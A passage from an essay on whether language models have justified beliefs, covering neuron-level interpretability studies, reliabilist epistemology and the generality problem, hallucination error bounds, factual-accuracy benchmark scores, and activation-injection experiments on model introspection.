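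In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this picture was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by both. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

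Cammarata proposes that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was random. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

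*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, provides firmer measurements. The researchers used a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

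Outside Goodfire, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's computation. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

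One of their neurons adds "John" when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The neuron's function is clear, but finding it is far from finding a belief, because "John" isn't a proposition and can't be true or false. The neuron also isn't the kind of common cause Davies wanted, because it serves two unrelated facts. If the belief about the Gospel is anywhere, it is in the combination of neurons that a question about the Gospel activates. Readable neurons make such combinations easier to study than they were in the 1990 networks, but they don't show that each belief has its own combination.

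*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts against the more optimistic readings. It repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Nobody could examine 286,000 neurons and identify the grounds of an answer. But the test measures what a model needs to predict all kinds of text, including grammar and punctuation, so recalling one fact may take far fewer neurons.

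Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two parts of a network can have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful, because the network passes many connections through a narrow channel. Someone who read only the weights might conclude that a model bases its beliefs about gardens on its beliefs about castles, even though the parts for gardens and castles are never active together. Researchers therefore have to watch the network produce an answer to find what that answer rests on.

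Other researchers doubt that much has changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. An earlier study of the image network AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that patterns across many neurons explained that network better than single neurons did. This result fits the older view as well as it fits Cammarata's view that some older designs were unusually messy.

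### Neurons as reasons for and against

A neuron might support a proposition without holding one. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each neuron as a reason that counts for or against propositions with a definite strength. In their theory, reasons can pull in different directions, like forces, and we add them up to get their joint effect.

To apply the theory, they choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. They identify a proposition with the set of situations in which it is true, so "The image shows a 3" is the set of images labelled 3. A neuron's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations across all the situations. The strength of the reason depends on how far this vector would shift the beliefs of someone who started with given probabilities. Each situation's probability is multiplied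 by *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The strength for a proposition is then

½ × log(odds of the proposition after the shift ÷ odds before it).

Suppose there are four equally likely images. Two show the digit 3, and the neuron's activations for them are 3 and 2. The other two show different digits, and its activations for them are 1 and 0. The odds that the image shows a 3 rise from 1 to (*e*³ + *e*²) ÷ (*e* + 1), which is *e*², or about 7.4. The probability rises from 50% to about 88%, and the strength is ½ × 2 = 1. A negative strength would make the neuron a reason against the proposition.

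Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a network that classified over 99% of handwritten digits correctly. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. The network then always failed to recognise the digit, except for 1, which it sometimes still recognised. It was harder to make the network misclassify an image as a particular digit, which worked about 60% of the time for digits other than 3, 4 and 9. So the strengths do identify neurons that affect the network's answers.

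This is an attractive way to describe a non-propositional justifier, because a neuron's activation isn't a premise but still supports some propositions over others. It also allows one neuron to support several propositions and weak reasons to add up to a strong one, as they do when a person recognises a face.

The strength of a single neuron doesn't by itself measure how much that neuron influences the network's answers. An engineer could double all of a neuron's activations and halve the weights on its outgoing connections, and the network would give exactly the same answers. In the example above, the strength would double from 1 to 2. Two networks that behave identically can therefore contain reasons of different strengths.

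A deeper problem is that the same calculation works for things that have no reasons. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the weather, so it too has a reasons vector, and it counts strongly for "It is hot today". In Hasan's terms, the height is evidence that indicates something, and such evidence can exist without anyone having it. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a propositional attitude of an agent, but their calculation needs only activations and a researcher's labels. It can show which propositions a neuron would support for an agent that had it as a reason, but not whether the network is such an agent.

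### Readable from outside

These studies can help a mentalist or a defender of a causal theory of basing. If the activations for Texas belong to the network's mental life and help to cause its answer in the right way, they may be its grounds whether or not it can detect them. An access internalist also requires the network to have access to its grounds. Causal tracing, editing and reasons vectors give information to researchers, who compare many runs of a network, label its inputs and alter its parts. The network does none of this when it answers a question. It uses the Texas activations to reach the answer "Austin", but nothing in the trace shows it forming a view about them.

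A model may nevertheless have access to some of its internal states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of representations that models can report, control and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the thought of Texas belongs to that set, an access internalist could count it among the model's reasons. The lookup from a landmark to its city seems more likely to be automatic, and models can describe such processing wrongly, as they do when explaining their own arithmetic.

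Showing the model what the researchers found would not help either. If someone traced how the model produced its answer about Koraku-en and pasted a report of the result into the prompt, the model could describe the mechanism correctly and even cite it in defence of its answer. But it would know about the mechanism only from reading the report, as a patient knows about a brain scan, and any other model given the same report would know just as much.

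## Measurements of reliability and what they show about justification

Reliabilists ask how often the process behind a model's answer about Koraku-en produces true beliefs, not whether the model has access to its own workings. To measure this with a list of questions and an answer key, someone first has to decide which questions test the same process.

### Goldman's theory and its clause on defeat

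In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman pointed out that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it. These processes don't have to be perfect, but he didn't specify exactly how reliable they must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague for a precise threshold.

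The theory has two main principles:

1. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that doesn't take other beliefs as input. Vision is an example.
2. A belief that comes directly from a process that does take other beliefs as input is justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, which means that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Inference is an example, and so is memory, as with Sally and the broccoli.

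A closing clause excludes all other beliefs, so a justified belief must have a history of good operations all the way back.

The principle that covers the answer "Okayama" depends on what the weights store. If they store a belief, answering the question is like remembering, and training must have produced that belief reliably. If they store only a competence, the process starts from a question rather than a belief, so it only has to be reliable. Goldman counted only operations inside the believer as parts of the process. This excludes the guidebooks, though their accuracy affects how often the process gives a true answer.

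The second principle can count the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning as justified even when such chains often contain mistakes. Suppose a model reasons in ten steps, and each step is right 95% of the time when the one before it was right. The model will complete all ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, yet each step is reliable enough to pass justification on to the next. Goldman acknowledged the problem and replied that people formed the ordinary notion of justification without noticing it.

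Goldman added a further condition to deal with defeaters. In his example, Jones has genuine memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later invented those memories. Jones keeps believing the memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but Goldman thought it clear that these beliefs were no longer justified. He therefore required that the believer have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them not to hold the belief. Jones did have such a process available, because he could have taken proper account of what his parents said.

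Goldman used "available" to cover such things as calling evidence to mind and working out what it implies, but not gathering new evidence. So a model wouldn't lose its justification just because it could have searched the web. It could lose that justification by ignoring a trustworthy note in the prompt saying that its answers about Japanese gardens were usually wrong, even if the note was mistaken.

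Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes two cases that this condition gets wrong. In the first, a staff member at an exhibition tells Dina that the red sculpture she sees is white but lit by red lights. The curator then explains that the staff member is thinking of another exhibition. Dina seems entitled to trust her eyes again. But believing the staff member is still a generally reliable process that she could use, so the condition still counts against her belief that the sculpture is red.

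The second case fits language models well. Harry sees a tree in good light and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, in his sceptical period, would advise people to believe, and he admires Unger so much that making such a prediction would lead him to suspend judgement about the tree. But he hasn't made one and has no reason to. A language model can imitate a sceptic too, and some models might withdraw a correct answer after doing so. It would be absurd if that ability alone made their answers unjustified. Beddor concludes that a process defeats a belief only if the believer has good reason to use it. However, Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions like "good reason".

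### Paul's instrumental beliefs

The philosopher L. A. Paul applied reliabilism to language models in January 2026. On Paul's account, a model can have an "instrumental belief", which is justified in a given context if the model reliably gives true answers there. A model can therefore be justified about geography but not about birthdays. Under this account, researchers can also test whether a model's beliefs are justified without first settling whether it has a mind.

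The drawback is that "belief" no longer means what it means in the rest of the debate. Goldman assumed that beliefs are psychological states and asked what caused them. Krzanowski and Lipińska deny that models have such states, and they could accept that a model has justified instrumental beliefs without changing their view, so the new term avoids their objection but doesn't answer it.

If an instrumental belief is whatever a model's answers express, some useful distinctions also become harder to draw. A model playing a character may write that Koraku-en is in Osaka while its activations represent the garden as being in Okayama. In the ordinary sense of "believe", we can say that the model believes one thing and writes another, but we can't say this using the instrumental definition. A thermometer and a searchable atlas would also have justified instrumental beliefs unless the definition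 excludes them, since both reliably give true answers in a context.

### Which process produced the answer

Suppose a model answers 90% of all questions correctly, with 99% on questions about capital cities but only 40% on questions about the birthdays of obscure people. Asked when a little-known botanist was born, it correctly answers "3 May". If the process that produced this belief was answering questions in general, it was 90% reliable and the belief is probably justified. If the process was answering questions about obscure people's birthdays, it was 40% reliable and the belief isn't justified. If it was answering this exact question, the model may be right every time.

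Every belief results from many types of process at once, and these types differ in reliability. This is the generality problem, which Goldman noticed in 1979 and Conee and Feldman later made a central objection to reliabilism.

Goldman suggested that the relevant types should be content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any topic. He wanted to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. In the invented case, this rule excludes the types for capitals and birthdays because they are defined by topic. That leaves the 90% figure, so the belief about the botanist's birthday counts as justified, which few people who knew the model's record on birthdays would accept.

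Other reliabilists appeal to how people ordinarily describe the ways others form beliefs. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the TV series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Beddor notes that ratings of a process's reliability also correlated strongly with ratings of how justified the belief was. But the characters were human, and people know how to describe what humans do. Someone might say that a language model remembered the botanist's birthday, predicted it or made it up, and those descriptions suggest quite different levels of reliability.

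Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He proposes that the relevant type is the complete algorithm that produced the belief, together with the values of any psychological variables that systematically affect how the algorithm runs. When Smith recognises a maple tree through a window, for example, the type includes the lighting, the size of the image on his retina and how he is distributing his attention, but not which shoes he is wearing or what day of the week it is.

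Engineers can read a network's algorithms from its files, while psychologists have to infer a person's from behaviour and brain scans. Even so, engineers still have to choose how broadly to define the process whose reliability they measure. If they define it as the sequence of additions and multiplications, which is the same for every question, the model has only one process, and it is 90% reliable. Suppose instead that they define it narrowly enough to fix every activation. If the software always picks the most probable token, the network gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, so each process is either always right or always wrong. Every true answer would then be justified and every false one unjustified.

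The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a similar objection to a proposal by James Beebe. Beebe starts with everything that the same algorithm produces and divides it until no further division would make a statistical difference. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied that this either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability the same as truth. The second problem is a real danger for a network, because researchers with enough data could keep finding differences until each input was its own type.

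The more useful facts about networks are at an intermediate level. Lindsey and colleagues distinguished a model's inference from Dallas through Texas to Austin from its direct association between the two cities. Inference and association are content-neutral, so researchers could measure the reliability of each across many topics. They could also treat the strength of an internal signal as one of Lyons's variables. Suppose the botanist's birthday produced a weak signal, and answers with weak signals were right 40% of the time whatever their subject. That figure would be relevant, and no one would have to define a process by topic. Researchers would still have to judge which differences matter, but this is less arbitrary than choosing a list of subjects.

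Juan Comesaña replies that the problem isn't special to reliabilism, because every theory of justified belief has to say what a belief is based on. He proposes always defining the relevant type by the belief formed and the evidence it is based on. Beddor agrees that every theory has the problem but doesn't think Comesaña has solved it, since there are many ways to describe the evidence too. In the botanist's case, the evidence might be the whole prompt, the botanist's name, or an association between that kind of name and a certain time of year.

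In later work, Goldman doubted that we need to identify a single type. His example is Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it. This is persuasive because Geraldine shoots in roughly the same way each time. The same reasoning would work for the model's answers about capitals, but someone who had seen only its overall score of 90% would misjudge its reliability about the botanist.

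Matthew Frise points out that reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were 20 years ago, so it isn't clear which years count when we assess a belief based on a forecast. A network becomes less reliable instead, because its weights stay the same after training while the world changes. Its answers about who is mayor of Okayama get worse each time the city elects someone new, though its answer about where the garden is should stay reliable much longer.

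### Facts that training mentions only once

There is a mathematical reason to expect errors about obscure birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, which is a model that has had pre-training but no post-training. They considered arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. Their proof assumes the following:

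- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers, so nothing learned about one person helps with another.
- The training examples contain no false answers, though some may say "I don't know".
- The training examples are independent random draws, and the model faces questions with the same distribution.

Let *N* be the number of training examples, and let *s* be the share of them that contain the only answer to their question anywhere in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

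error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing the probability the model gives to the answers it rates above a certain threshold with how often those answers occur.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. Then *s* is 0.2. There are 364 wrong answers to each question, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The model's error rate must therefore be at least about 18% minus δ.

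The reasoning behind the theorem goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good on estimating how often something new will turn up. If 20% of the training examples concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further examples from the same source will concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. The model can't infer those birthdays from its training examples. If it answers such questions as often as the source does, nearly all of its answers will be wrong. It could avoid these errors by always outputting "I don't know", but it would then be badly calibrated, so δ would be large. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the training text better.

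The errors this result guarantees concern facts that the model has never seen, not facts it has seen only once. The facts seen once help estimate how many unseen facts there are. If a model saw the botanist's birthday once and learned it, the theorem doesn't count against its belief. Nor does it count against the belief about Koraku-en, which many pages support. The limit also doesn't apply directly to a model that has learned in post-training to admit ignorance, or to one that can look things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess anyway because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

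### Accuracy and confidence in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in six domains. A model's index is the number of questions it gets right minus the number it gets wrong, per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The highest score has since risen to 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and by late 2026 to 67, for Claude Fable 5.2.

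At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its index of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so about 87% of its definite answers were right. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% correctly with an index of 43, which implies about 24% wrong and again about 9% declined or partly answered. About 74% of its definite answers were right. The newer model is more reliable mainly because it answers more questions correctly, and hardly at all because it declines more often.

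Claude Fable 5.2 still has trouble recognising when it doesn't know an answer. It failed to answer about 21% of questions correctly, and in more than half of those cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. For a while the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A small model can achieve that by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Reliabilism assesses only the beliefs that a believer forms, so those refusals don't count against the model, however little it knows.

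The benchmark gives a real example of the generality problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led overall, Artificial Analysis reported that models from three laboratories led in the six domains, and it advised people to choose a model for their own use. One overall figure therefore can't settle whether a model's answers about law and medicine are justified. These figures also aren't a fair test of the belief about Koraku-en, because the questions were chosen to be hard.

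Declining to answer is also a crude way to express doubt. A model could instead output 60% confidence in an answer, and some reliabilists assess such degrees of belief by calibration. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%, on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and so on.

Goldman objected that a believer can be calibrated without being sensible. The invented model could achieve perfect calibration by assigning 90% confidence to every answer, since it is right 90% of the time. Its confidence would be too low for capitals and far too high for birthdays. Jeffrey Dunn replies that we should also consider how the process would do in other realistic situations. If people asked about birthdays more often, the model would be right less than 90% of the time and would no longer be calibrated.

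The Brier score, another measure, is the square of the difference between a degree of belief and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. On birthdays, a model that always reports 90% confidence averages 0.49, while one that always reports 40% averages 0.24. The score correctly favours the second model, whose confidence matches its accuracy. But 0.24 is still much worse than the 0.01 or so that the same model would get for reporting 99% confidence about capitals. Dunn and Weng Hong Tang object that a theory based on this score would never count a moderate degree of belief as highly justified, even when the evidence calls for one. The objection is a good one, because moderate confidence that the botanist was born in spring is exactly right if the model's evidence makes that only probable.

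### A score on a test and reliability in use

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a model's score on a random sample of cases is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further cases from the same source, provided researchers never used the sample to train or choose the model. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points. Accuracy on the training data guarantees much less, because a deep network can closely fit pure noise and then fail on new cases. Even a careful test doesn't guarantee accuracy on cases from a different source.

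*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) illustrates this with a case based on research by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of people without Covid come from one public dataset, and those of people with it come from another. The network does extremely well on test images from the same two datasets. But it has partly learned to tell which dataset an image came from, using clues such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It does less well on X-rays from elsewhere, because those clues are unrelated to Covid there.

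Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Goldman said that a process's reliability could mean how often it actually leads to the truth or how often it would in other realistic circumstances. He left the choice open because people usually assume that the two are about the same, but here they differ. Reliabilists can sensibly say that whether a belief formed in the hospital is justified depends on how the network performs on patients there, however well it did on the test.

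Even reliability in use can be misleading. Suppose, to extend the example with invented numbers, that all the hospital's X-rays resemble the dataset of people without Covid, so the network classifies every patient as not having Covid. If 10% of the patients have Covid, it is right for the other 90% but misses every case. Vandenburgh similarly points out that if only 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely detects it will mostly be right, even if its answers have almost no connection with the disease.

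Vandenburgh argues that people who use such a network may be justified in believing its answers just because it is reliable, but that they have knowledge only if they couldn't easily have been wrong. If so, a reliabilist can admit that these users may lack knowledge and still hold that they are justified. But it is hard to accept that the network itself is justified in answering "no Covid". A doctor who knew that 90% of patients were healthy would have a reason to bet that the next one was. The network has no such information and would give the same answer if everyone were ill.

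According to Grote and colleagues, Stefan Buijsman has refined reliabilism with examples from machine learning. He requires a process to be reliable only across situations similar to the actual one, but the range must be wide enough that the connection between input and output is not an accident. If the range included patients who have Covid, the hospital network's beliefs could fail to count as justified. A model's beliefs about capitals could still be justified despite its record on birthdays. Someone would still have to decide which situations count as similar, which is the generality problem again.

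### Adding evidence

One way to repair reliabilism is to combine it with evidentialism, the view that justification depends on how well the believer's evidence supports the belief. In the simplest version, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the believer's total evidence supports it. This accounts for defeat, because Jones's evidence includes what his parents told him. It also rules out the clairvoyant Norman's belief about the president, for which he has no evidence. But the beliefs of the evil demon's victim still count as unjustified, because the processes that form them are unreliable.

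Comesaña's version requires the belief to be based on evidence. A model can easily meet this condition when it answers from a guidebook page in its prompt. Without such a page, the model seems not to meet it, so its belief would be unjustified however reliable it was.

Beddor's own proposal is more favourable to networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal is that a psychological state is a reason for a belief if the believer has a reliable process that tends to produce the belief when given that state as input. If the activations that represent the question "Where is Koraku-en?" count as psychological states, they might then be a reason to believe that the garden is in Okayama. That's odd, because a question doesn't normally support its own answer. Whatever the network retrieves at the lookup is a better candidate, if that state can be distinguished from the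 belief itself.

These theories also have to explain what it means for evidence to support a belief. Comesaña once thought that evidence supports a belief if it makes the belief objectively likely to be true. He changed his mind because of cases such as a trainee doctor who sees a set of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but who hasn't learned of the connection. It seems wrong to say that the symptoms support the trainee's believing that the patient has that disease.

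The X-ray network raises a related difficulty. Within the two datasets, the space above a patient's shoulders does make Covid more or less likely. If support required only likelihood, the network would have good evidence there. To explain why the space is a bad reason, an evidentialist needs an idea of support that doesn't rest on frequencies alone. Comesaña now uses one, but Beddor points out that this means giving up on explaining justification in terms of reliability alone. That may be worth giving up, because someone who only counts correct answers can't tell a network that detects disease from one that detects which dataset an image came from until the two networks give different answers.

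### Adding competence and reflection

Ernest Sosa's amendment concerns the believer's abilities. He compares beliefs to an archer's shots and calls a shot apt if it is accurate because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and skilful but not apt. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, which is a disposition to reach the truth. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

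On Sosa's theory, the answer "Okayama" could be apt if the model has a stable ability to recall the locations of famous places and the answer is right because of that ability. "3 May" wouldn't be apt if the model had guessed. The X-ray network's correct answers on the test come from a real skill, but the skill is recognising datasets. Sosa's theory usefully directs attention to why an answer is right, but it also faces a version of the generality problem, because someone has to say whether the competence is for answering questions in general or only questions about famous places.

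To have reflective knowledge, the model would need to judge competently that its answer came from a competence. That judgement needs a check that could show the model's answers to be wrong, such as comparing them with an atlas. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge was right. After many such checks, she concludes that it is generally reliable. A model that checked its answers only by asking itself the same questions again would be doing much the same thing.

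A believer can also be wrong about which process produced a belief. In discussing Goldman's later idea of "weak" justification, Sosa imagines someone who attributes a belief to a process they consider unreliable, when a different and equally unreliable process produced it. If they could not have found out that the real process was unreliable, the belief can count as weakly justified. Yet they are hardly blameless, since they kept a belief they thought was badly formed. Likewise, if a model took the birthdays it gave to be guesses and believed them anyway, the fact that they really came from a faulty lookup would not excuse it.

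Angjelin Hila argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models have at most reliabilist justification. They reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established by reflection, but they have no reflective justification for it themselves. Hila holds that reflective knowledge requires a believer to understand the basis on which a claim is true or, failing that, to consistently assess the reliability of its sources. The believer must also have a duty to do these things within its area of competence.

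This mostly fits the answer about Koraku-en, which depends on the work of people who visited the garden, mapped it and wrote guidebooks. It fits other answers less well. If a user pastes in two timetables and the model works out a connection that nobody has looked for before, the model has used information from people to reach a conclusion that didn't come from them. The networks that read retinas are a stronger example, because they could tell men's eyes from women's when no specialist could. They aren't language models, but they show that a network's reliability doesn't have to come from conclusions that people have already justified.

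Calling a model "reliable" is also too general, since the same model may be reliable about capitals and unreliable about botanists. Sosa would reject Hila's further claim that only internalist justification produces knowledge. If Sosa is right, a model that met his conditions for competence and belief would know where Koraku-en is, as a dog knows where its bowl is, even if it never reflected on how it knew.

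## Experiments on whether language models can report their own grounds

A language model asked how it knows where Koraku-en is will probably mention guidebooks or general knowledge. It could give the same reply without detecting anything about itself, because its training text contains many people explaining their beliefs. Access internalists need to know whether the model is detecting something about itself or only reproducing that kind of explanation. Researchers can investigate this by changing a model's activations and seeing whether its reports change too.

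To meet the strictest internalist demands, a believer would have to be able to detect something about its own internal state, report what caused an answer, and judge whether that cause was a good reason for the answer. People sometimes have some of these abilities without the others. Someone may notice that they feel uneasy about a builder without knowing why, or may know that his accent put them off without seeing that this is a bad reason. Access internalists who require only awareness of the grounds ask for the first two abilities but not the third.

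### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could detect a "thought" put into it. To get a pattern for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for similar prompts about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

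A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025 and one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it produced no false reports of one.

Lindsey set four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

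1. Accuracy: the description is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so fails this test.
3. Internality: the state affects the description from inside, and not through text the model has already written. A model fails if it notices that all its replies mention the sea and concludes that it has the sea on its mind.
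4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to output "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the likeliest.

The experiment provides good evidence that some replies met the first three criteria, but only indirect evidence for the fourth. The model normally answers "no" when asked if it detects a thought, and a tendency to talk about bread wouldn't obviously change that answer to "yes". Injections might make the model say "yes" more often to any question, so Lindsey also injected patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The injections didn't make it say "yes" to those more often.

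Most trials still failed. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean" added, the model denied having an injected thought, then said that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Even in successful trials, the model often added uncheckable details about how the thought felt.

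Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what causes an output. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. The model normally described the word as an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intentional, even though it hadn't produced it. So its reports of intention seem to depend on its earlier activations, and not only on the text.

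Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each task, Qwen3-235B detected an injection 53.9% of the time but named the right concept only 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also the other model's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread", but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect that something was unusual without detecting what it was. On their view, correct guesses happen because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

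Some of the detections may also reflect a general tendency to say strange things after an injection. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

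Access internalism requires more than detecting that something is unusual, because someone can feel that something is off about an answer without knowing what the answer rests on. A mechanism that responds only to anomalies would also miss the grounds of ordinary answers. When a model answers from a guidebook page that a user has pasted in, for example, its processing contains no anomaly to detect.

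### What an outsider could work out

A model's report about itself can be correct without being introspective. Software that runs a language model has a temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier finding that a model could write a sentence and then correctly say whether its temperature was high or low. Later tests showed that the model inferred the temperature from the sentence's style. It usually reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after a request for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. A different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

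Aoki and colleagues therefore require strict privileged access. A model has this access to a fact about itself if it can work out the fact because its internal states encode it, but an outsider who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. This means that the report must come from a state that represents another of the model's states. A state that represents Texas is first-order, while one that represents the model's reliance on Texas would be second-order. Their counterexample is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate and would respond to something hidden from outsiders, but it wouldn't represent the activations as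 its own states.

Singh and colleagues then reanalysed three kinds of experiment. In the first, other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which seemed to show knowledge of its own activations. But in the reanalysis, simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues chose a pattern unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label, so it had probably been sorting the sentences by meaning.

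The second experiment bears directly on grounds. Other researchers had given models false evidence that conflicted with stored facts, such as a text saying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured inside the model how strongly it favoured the stored answer and the one from the text, divided each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no other part of the prompt:

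| Accuracy in predicting the level | Llama 3 70B | Classifier | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the stored answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the answer in the text | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

If a model could detect whether "Okayama" came from memory or from a page in the prompt, it could report something important about the basis of its answer. These results don't show that models have this ability, because a classifier whose input didn't include the conflict predicted its outcome at least as well. That classifier may have relied on something as simple as how often the names appear in text.

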